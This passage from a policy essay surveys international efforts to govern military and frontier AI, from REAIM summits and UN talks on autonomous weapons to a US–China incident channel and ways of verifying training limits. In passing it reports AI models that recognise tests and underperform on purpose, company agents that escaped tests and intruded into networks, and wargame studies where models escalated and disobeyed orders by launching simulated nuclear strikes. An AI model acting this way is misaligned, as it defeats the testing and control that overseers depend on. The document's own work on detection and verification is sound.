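More than 50 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action after the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. More than 60 endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. The Seoul text came closer to addressing frontier risk than most military documents, because it stressed the need to stop AI from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

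Support fell at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its 20 principles at the summit, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, later counted 40 endorsements in its comparison of the three summits, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Ukraine. It was the first of the three summits at which neither the United States nor China endorsed the text.

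The signatories affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and stressed risk assessments, robust testing and training. They also encouraged states to share information about national oversight "where consistent with national security". That condition lets a state withhold almost anything, but even a general description of who approves a system would be more than many armed forces publish now. RSIS doubts whether there will be another summit, and argues that any future one would have to do more than produce documents.

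### The UN General Assembly resolutions

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea had proposed. Only Russia and North Korea voted against it. The resolution covers AI used in weapons and for tasks such as intelligence and logistics. It affirmed that international law applies throughout the life of a military AI system and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. A further resolution in 2025 led to informal talks, and the first meeting was due in Geneva in June 2026, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*.

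General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states. The 2024 text mainly encourages discussion and cooperation, and creates no duty to test a system or report a failure. Its advantage over REAIM is that every UN member can take part, including states not invited to the summits.

The Assembly deals with autonomous weapons in a separate series of resolutions. On 29 October 2026, its First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a new resolution by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and China abstained, according to Fakti.bg's *UN begins debate on “killer robots”*. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, described the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument, but the Assembly couldn't make the Geneva conference negotiate one.

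### The talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Its parties, now 128 states, have discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2014. These weapons do not have to use AI, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out, although AI may make their behaviour harder to predict.

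In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed 11 non-binding guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons. Under these principles, states that develop or acquire such weapons should consider safeguards against hacking and false data, and the risk that terrorists might obtain the weapons. Risk assessments should be part of design, testing and deployment. The principles leave each state to decide which safeguards are enough.

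By the convention's review conference in November 2026, government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. The United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines instead, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026).

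The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Government experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported that the parties agreed on "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate". Diplomats told reporters that Russian objections to the rules of procedure had already forced the cancellation of some formal sessions (InfoCom, *ΟΗΕ*, 2026).

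Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", while Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), citing the Guardian, described a collapse. The push for a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty failed, but the experts now have the job of developing an instrument, which goes further than the previous decade's discussions. The main obstacle is still the consensus rule, which lets a single party block the result. The Guardian noted that the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, although a 2003 protocol covers clearing unexploded munitions.

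Supporters of a ban could negotiate outside the convention, as other states did with the 1997 Ottawa Convention on landmines. The United States never joined that treaty, but WGCU reported that it gradually stopped deploying mines and reduced its stockpile. On that account, a treaty can influence even a country that rejects it. The comparison has become less encouraging since five European countries bordering Russia left the landmine treaty in 2025 and 2026. An autonomous weapons treaty that the main military powers did not join would also not bind the states best able to build such weapons.

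### Why these agreements regulate uses

All of these instruments deal with what armed forces do with AI, and the Geneva talks deal only with weapons. None sets rules for the general-purpose models that may underlie many military systems. One reason is that the talks on autonomous weapons began years before armed forces could buy a language model that writes code, reads reports and recommends targets. Another is that governments can agree on how a commander should use a weapon without opening their companies' models to foreign inspectors.

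The legal argument for this approach is that humanitarian law applies to how AI is used. It requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Whether an attack is lawful depends on facts that inspecting a model beforehand could not reveal. For example, a soldier who is a lawful target may be wounded or trying to surrender a minute later. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser to the Red Cross, told WGCU that autonomous weapons might miss the signals humans use to tell the difference.

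States have taken the same approach to other technologies. In 1995 the parties to the convention banned lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but still allowed laser rangefinders and surgical lasers. A rule about use can also outlast changes in technology. If engineers replaced the language model in a targeting system with a different kind of program, the commander would still have to protect civilians.

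The objection is that one flawed model can affect many uses at once. Suppose ten allied offices build systems on the same model, and the model ignores the word "not" in one of every 3,000 reports. If each office runs 300 independent tests, each has about a 10% chance of seeing the flaw. There is about a 63% chance that at least one office sees it, but the offices that miss it will learn of it only if they are told. Each office could follow the declaration's rule on testing for well-defined uses and still deploy a system with the flaw.

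The same flaw can also defeat a backup. If a headquarters uses one AI system to propose targets and another to check them, and both are built on the same model, both may misread the same report. A review that examined each system separately could easily miss this.

A defender of the current approach could answer that the flaw's harm depends on the system. Dropping the word "not" from "civilians have not left the building" could kill people, while the same mistake in a report about spare parts might only delay a repair. On this view, banning the model everywhere would be excessive, and each commander is best placed to judge what the flaw means for a particular task. Humanitarian law would also require a commander who knew of the flaw to take feasible precautions against it.

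That answer is convincing about who should decide on a use, but it holds only if the commander knows about the flaw. An agreement could meet the objection by requiring states to record which model each system uses and to warn one another about serious flaws, without regulating the models themselves. Britain already does part of this at home. A model must come with information about its known errors and weaknesses, and risk owners must make sure they have that information before reusing the model. Organisations must also have ways of learning about risks in other AI projects.

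Sharing warnings about flaws between countries would be harder, because a warning could show an enemy how to exploit the flaw. NATO could begin with its members, which already share secrets and increasingly buy from the same few suppliers. Rivals would plausibly warn each other only about flaws that endanger both sides, such as one that makes an early-warning system report missiles that do not exist.

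## The debate over shared international standards for frontier risk

The agreements on military AI regulate how armed forces use it. Since 2023 governments have also discussed common standards for the most capable models, whoever uses them. They agree that such models could cause very serious harm, but outside the European Union they have not agreed on binding rules for developing them.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

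Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that frontier models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of control, but set no limits on the models.

In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, one of them Chinese, promised to publish thresholds beyond which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model they couldn't keep below those thresholds. A group of governments agreed to work on shared thresholds, but China did not join them.

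The next two summits attracted more signatures but gave frontier risk less attention. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain declined to sign, and the British government said the text did not deal adequately with national security. In New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries and organisations, this time including the United States, endorsed a declaration mostly about sharing the benefits of AI.

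The governments at Bletchley also commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. More than 100 experts contributed to the February 2026 edition, which warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. The report summarises evidence and does not recommend policies. The United States declined to endorse the 2026 edition.

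In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a similar body, a scientific panel of 40 experts, along with an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel may not prescribe policy, and its work covers only non-military AI.

### Calls to slow development

In 2026 the debate turned to the speed of AI development. An open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, called for developers to pace it, as did *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that Anthropic's Dario Amodei published on 12 September. Amodei proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. On 23 September Amodei and Altman spoke to the UN Security Council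 about AI's risks.

The later steps are much harder than the first. A company can admit evaluators on its own, but competitors that agree to slow down together might break competition law. Global cooperation depends on governments, and any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a binding Council decision.

Executives at the same company do not always agree. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. On 22 November, his chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in an essay that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of an AI a thousand times more capable than themselves, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Wang urged researchers to leave the "default path". Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared the essay and called for Congress to pause advanced AI development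 and ban artificial superintelligence.

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

Direct talks between the United States and China have made more practical progress than the summits have. Under President Biden they held one round of AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. President Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to begin work between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai welcomed this as a more pragmatic framework. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* found the promise of the new channels uncertain.

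The US and Chinese leaders' September summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement, as *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted at the time. But the two governments then announced a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and a dialogue that would meet by November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* found that their accounts were similar, except that the White House said the leaders had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence".

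US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the channel would let either side promptly report a serious incident. He also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Stephen Wu, a fund manager quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion by AI or a market crash.

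If an American company's agents escaped from a test and entered a Chinese power company's network, Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from American addresses. Beijing could use the channel to call Washington, and an American official could truthfully say that the government ordered no attack. That might calm the crisis, but the official couldn't explain what happened if the developer didn't know yet. OpenAI needed about a week to link its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. The channel would therefore work much better if developers had to report such incidents quickly to their own government, which US federal guidance only asks them to do.

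Political disputes could also close the channel when the two countries most need it. China suspended an earlier hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but rarely used it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Their defence officials began a new working group on crisis communication on 2 and 3 November 2026.

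Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua said only that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). One reason to wait for Beijing's confirmation is that, after the May summit, a White House fact sheet claimed agreements on Iran and North Korea that Chinese statements did not affirm (the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*, 2026).

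Bessent also described the understanding both as involving humans in "any" military decision that AI makes and as involving them before a "major" operation begins. A general who launched an attack and then let drones choose every target would satisfy the second description but perhaps not the first. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

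In early December, it was still unclear whether officials had held the separate AI dialogue due in November. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI (NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*). But Washington had tightened chip restrictions three days before the meeting, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new curbs could test the improvement in relations. The leaders may discuss AI again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said he expects China to be represented there, according to Sputnik Türkiye's *Trump* (2026).

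### The argument for common standards

The argument for shared standards starts from the premise that serious harms cross borders. The agents that breached Services Australia came from an American company, and a virus made with a model's help would spread regardless of where the model was trained. A sceptic can reply that countries should protect themselves by repairing their networks and screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would also work against criminals who would ignore an international standard. But Australia learned of its breach 84 days late, and only the developer or its government could have told it sooner. Cross-border harm is therefore a good argument for a duty to warn other countries, but a weaker one for rules on how a foreign company trains its models.

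The second premise is that competition makes each state less careful than it would be alone. Trump delayed his order on testing frontier models because he feared for the American lead over China, and Bessent said on 20 November that this lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Competition can also reward caution, because an army with unreliable AI may lose battles, and the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June without waiting for China to do the same. However, an army's interest in reliability mostly prevents failures that hurt the army itself, and the restrictions on Anthropic lasted only nineteen days. Neither is evidence that a state would hold back for a year while its rival continued.

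The argument also assumes that governments can write useful minimum standards. So far they have not chosen the same ones. The EU and California set different training thresholds, and the American cyber benchmark is secret. A treaty that fixed any of these standards could be out of date before countries ratified it.

In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) suggests a way around this, modelled on international banking rules. The Basel Committee sets common standards for banks, national supervisors apply them, and the committee revises them every few years. For AI, supervisors in different countries would collect reports in the same format on four subjects: dangerous capabilities, signs of autonomy or loss of control, security breaches, and alignment failures such as backdoors. They would review the format at least once a year. Companies would report what they found without revealing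 trade secrets.

This is a good answer for incident reports, which need a shared format more than a precise number, but it is less convincing for safety thresholds. Bank supervisors start from accounts that auditors can check, whereas Mehta's measures of AI risk are estimates. International banking standards also did not prevent the 2008 financial crisis. Mehta acknowledges that neither of the two American agencies he would put in charge can currently require companies to report AI incidents.

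The last premise is that inspectors can check compliance without learning secrets. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) give the main reason for doubt, which is that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides accept, while AI has no comparable method for detecting dangerous behaviour in advance. A full examination of a model would also let an inspector steal it. The reply is that some standards need much less than a full examination. For example, an inspector can count chips or confirm that a test took place without seeing the model's parameters.

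A government can consistently support an incident hotline and reject a verified pause, because the hotline depends on little more than the first premise, while the pause depends on all four.

### What governments want

The United States accepts exchanges with China but rejects international regulation. VOA reported that Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, though he added that people had to watch the technology carefully. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve talks. Chan thought an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

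China speaks more favourably about common rules. In September Xi told Trump that their countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account cited in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). In Shenzhen he again called for human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). China also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July, mainly from the Global South (Asia Times, 2026). But its support for rules in general doesn't show that it would accept inspectors.

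The EU would gain if other countries recognised tests done under its AI Act, but it has no power to offer its members' military systems for inspection. Britain's AI Security Institute relies on developers for access to American models, so Britain has a reason to prefer cooperation on testing over rules that the United States opposes.

States outside the leading group often care more about access to AI than about its extreme risks, as the New Delhi summit showed. They may still be harmed by another country's model that they have no say over, which helps explain why so many voted for the UN panel. A few have influence over the leaders. The Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips, Taiwan manufactures most of the chips, and South Korea supplies much of their memory. A system for tracking chips would be hard to run without these three countries.

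### Five proposals compared

| Proposal | What a state would do | What it would reveal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | Warn another state of a serious event | That something went wrong | Nobody has defined an incident |
| Shared definitions and thresholds | Use common terms and danger levels | Which models it considers dangerous | Agreed words may hide different tests |
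| Mutual recognition of tests | Accept another state's results | Test methods and some results | Secret benchmarks |
| Verified limits on training | Keep training below an agreed size or capability | Chips, data centres and records of their use | Hidden or rented computing power |
| Pause | Stop training more capable models | The same, with closer checks | A state that cheats could gain a large lead |

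Shared definitions would make a hotline more useful with little extra effort. For example, two governments could agree that each must warn the other within 24 hours if an AI system enters the other's critical infrastructure without authorization. They would not need to agree first on what counts as superintelligence.

Mutual recognition of test results could spare developers from repeating the same test in every country. The American and British AI institutes jointly tested two models in late 2024, so allies at least can work together on testing. But a state would need to know how thorough another's test had been. Mehta proposes counting testers' hours and reducing the count when they had less access to the model. An hour with full access to a model's internals would have a weight of 1, and an hour of ordinary online use 0.2. On that scale, 1,000 hours of ordinary use would count as 200,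 less than 300 hours with full access. The weights are placeholders, but publishing such an adjustment would discourage states from treating a superficial test as equal to a thorough one.

This step would be awkward for the United States because its cyber benchmark is classified. Another country can't recognise a test whose contents it isn't allowed to see, and it might not want to rely on a pass mark the NSA chose. The two countries could start with NIST's unclassified evaluations instead.

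Verified limits and a pause would affect the United States and China differently. Bessent believes that China is many years behind in chips. If so, a freeze would suit Washington as long as nobody cheated, but Beijing would be agreeing to stay behind. A limit that let China catch up would instead require Washington to give up its lead. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, suggested in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two sides might build trust on trade by starting with easier subjects. A narrow incident channel would fit that approach.

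### When compliance pays

How much checking a standard needs depends on what a state gains by breaking it and what it loses if caught. Suppose a state gains 10 units of advantage by breaking the standard and loses 40 to sanctions and countermeasures if caught. If the chance of detection is p, its expected gain is 10 − 40p, which is 6 when p is 10%, zero at 25% and −10 at 50%. The state therefore does better by complying only when the chance of detection exceeds 25%.

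The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the state keeps its 10 units after detection, as it might if it had already trained a powerful model. If it lost them, the expected result would be 10 − 50p, and the break-even chance of detection would fall to 20%. If it kept them but other states imposed sanctions only half the time, the expected penalty would fall to 20 units, and the break-even chance would rise to 50%.

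The stakes matter even more. If a government believed that the first state to build a certain model would gain a lasting advantage worth 50, the prospect of losing 40 if caught would not deter it, even if detection were certain. This is the hardest problem for a pause. The people who most favour a pause tend to believe that the next models will be extraordinarily powerful, but a government that shares this belief has the most to gain from cheating. It would see less to gain if it also expected to lose control of such a model, so agreement on the danger could improve compliance as much as better inspection would.

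False accusations also raise the detection rate needed to deter cheating. If inspectors wrongly accuse a compliant state 5% of the time and it suffers the same loss of 40, compliance carries an expected loss of 2. The chance of detection must then exceed 30% for compliance to be the better choice. Suppose also that 10 states in 100 cheat, and inspectors catch 30% of them. Inspectors would correctly accuse 3 states and wrongly accuse 4 or 5, so most accusations would be false. A sensible agreement would treat a first alarm as grounds for a closer look and impose sanctions only after that.

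### What inspectors can verify now

Chips are the easiest part of AI to count, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. An international register could start with those companies' sales records, although it would miss smuggled chips and those sold before it began. Inspectors could also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a signal and timing the response. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away.

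A chip's location does not reveal who is using it. The American restrictions of 16 November also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power (The Straits Times). An inspector who found every chip in its registered building would still need the owner's customer records to identify the users.

Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity and give off so much heat. A training run of 10^26 operations would need about 32,000 chips to finish in 90 days, if each chip completed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, the chips would draw about 45 megawatts, enough for a small city. A state that could wait a year would need only about 8,000 chips and 11 megawatts, which would be much easier to conceal among ordinary data centres. More efficient chips will also allow the same run to fit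 in a smaller building, which will be harder for inspectors to find.

From the outside, a data centre that is training a forbidden model can look much like one that is answering customers' questions. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors could later compare the snapshots with the developer's records and repeat small parts of the training to check that the records are accurate. This would reveal less than handing over the whole model. The scheme would require trustworthy hardware and a way to stop developers from using unregistered chips. No government is known to use it.

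Evaluations can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't prove that it lacks one. Mehta notes that some models recognise tests and deliberately underperform. A state could also show inspectors a weaker model than the one it uses. Inspectors could detect the substitution by comparing the hashes of the two models, if they had access to both.

Outsiders may be able to detect some incidents without a treaty. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists for *Signals in the Noise* and identified 12 kinds of observable trace that an AI system outside human control might leave. They would start by collecting conversations that users publish and looking for unexpected connections between computers. They would also compare what a system tells its operators with what it does. They propose an international monitoring body independent of the developers and of any single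 government.

Bollinger and colleagues consider traffic to the few cloud companies that run frontier models the most promising place to look for signs of loss of control. A powerful agent without its own copy of the model has to contact one of these companies for each step of its reasoning. Bollinger and colleagues say that monitors could watch this traffic without privileged access, but they rate the method as only moderately feasible, and their interviewees compared it to signals intelligence. An independent body would probably need the cloud companies to share data. The researchers accept that public sources alone cannot detect loss of control with high confidence or in real time, and they had no confirmed case on which to test their methods. They published three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, which might now provide a partial test.

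### Where the nuclear comparison holds

Nuclear arms control shows that distrustful rivals can still agree on limits and checks. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors enforced the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not another that looked the same from outside. The two missiles carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons each emitted, without opening them.

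Training a frontier model resembles enriching uranium in that both need specialised equipment from a few suppliers and a large site that uses a lot of power. The resemblance mostly ends when training is finished, because a model is a file, and a state that deletes one copy in front of inspectors may have kept another. Inspectors would learn little from counting copies of a model the way they count missiles, since anyone with one copy can make more.

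Fujimoto and Benz repeat two other differences between AI and nuclear weapons that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison identified in 2023. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments built nuclear weapons, and AI changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. The first START treaty took nine years from first talks to signature. Frontier models now need some of the largest data centres in the world, so Kissinger and Allison's further point that advances in AI come from small laboratories is less true of them.

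Nuclear arms control is also a less encouraging example than it used to be. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it, and New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026. Good inspection can expose a violation, but it can't preserve an agreement that the parties no longer want.

Fujimoto and Benz concede that it may be too early for AI arms control. They point to Cold War confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of limits. The incident channel is one such measure. Another could be each side explaining which military decisions it never gives to AI.

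Experiments suggest why the risk of AI escalating a conflict would be worth discussing. Fujimoto and Benz report a 2024 study in which five language models played the leaders of invented countries. All five tended to escalate conflicts, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some disobeyed orders by launching simulated nuclear strikes. The settings were artificial and the models are now old, so the results don't predict how a current military system would behave. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that governments still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. American and Chinese officials could write such scenarios together without revealing how their own systems work.

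### Standards for classified systems

Most proposals for civilian standards exclude military systems, as the UN panel and the EU's AI Act already do. This exemption could defeat a limit on training, because a state that wanted to cheat would do so at military sites, which inspectors could not enter. Suppose inspectors have a 60% chance of detecting a forbidden training run in a civilian data centre and a 5% chance in a military one. Using the payoffs from the earlier calculation, a state that breaks the standard loses 14 on average at the civilian site but gains 8 at the military one. The average chance of detection across the country's data centres hardly matters, because the state chooses where to train.

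The exemption does less damage to weaker standards. A hotline would still be useful if it covered only commercial models, since the agents that caused the incidents of 2026 belonged to companies. Testing commercial models would also protect armed forces that buy them. But the military may train a model further after delivery, and the earlier results might then no longer apply.

Nuclear law offers a compromise between secrecy and inspection. Countries without nuclear weapons that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept inspections of their nuclear material. They may withdraw some of it for a permitted military use, such as fuel for submarine reactors, if they tell the International Atomic Energy Agency how much. The inspectors then know how much material is missing from their count, but do not learn how the submarine works.

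A similar rule for AI would let each state declare a number of chips for secret military use and open the rest to inspection. Its effect would depend heavily on the size of the exempt pool. With the chips in the earlier example, a pool of 100,000 could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about a month, so the limit would have very little effect. A pool of 5,000 would need about 19 months. The smaller pool might be enough to run existing models for a headquarters, but an army that wanted AI in thousands of vehicles and offices would ask for far more chips.

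States have sometimes accepted inspectors at military sites. American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile bases, and the Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections of military sites at short notice, although the host may cover sensitive equipment. These agreements concerned weapons that the parties had decided to limit or give up. Armed forces, by contrast, want AI for tasks ranging from ordering fuel to targeting, and inspections could expose the systems' weaknesses to an enemy.

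The United States seems unlikely to accept inspections of its classified AI systems soon, and China, which publishes less about its own, seems no more likely to. Both might accept a narrow commitment that restricts them little, such as keeping nuclear weapons under human control, because neither wants to start a nuclear war by mistake. Outsiders could not easily verify such a commitment, because a computer that recommends a launch might run the same software as one that orders it.
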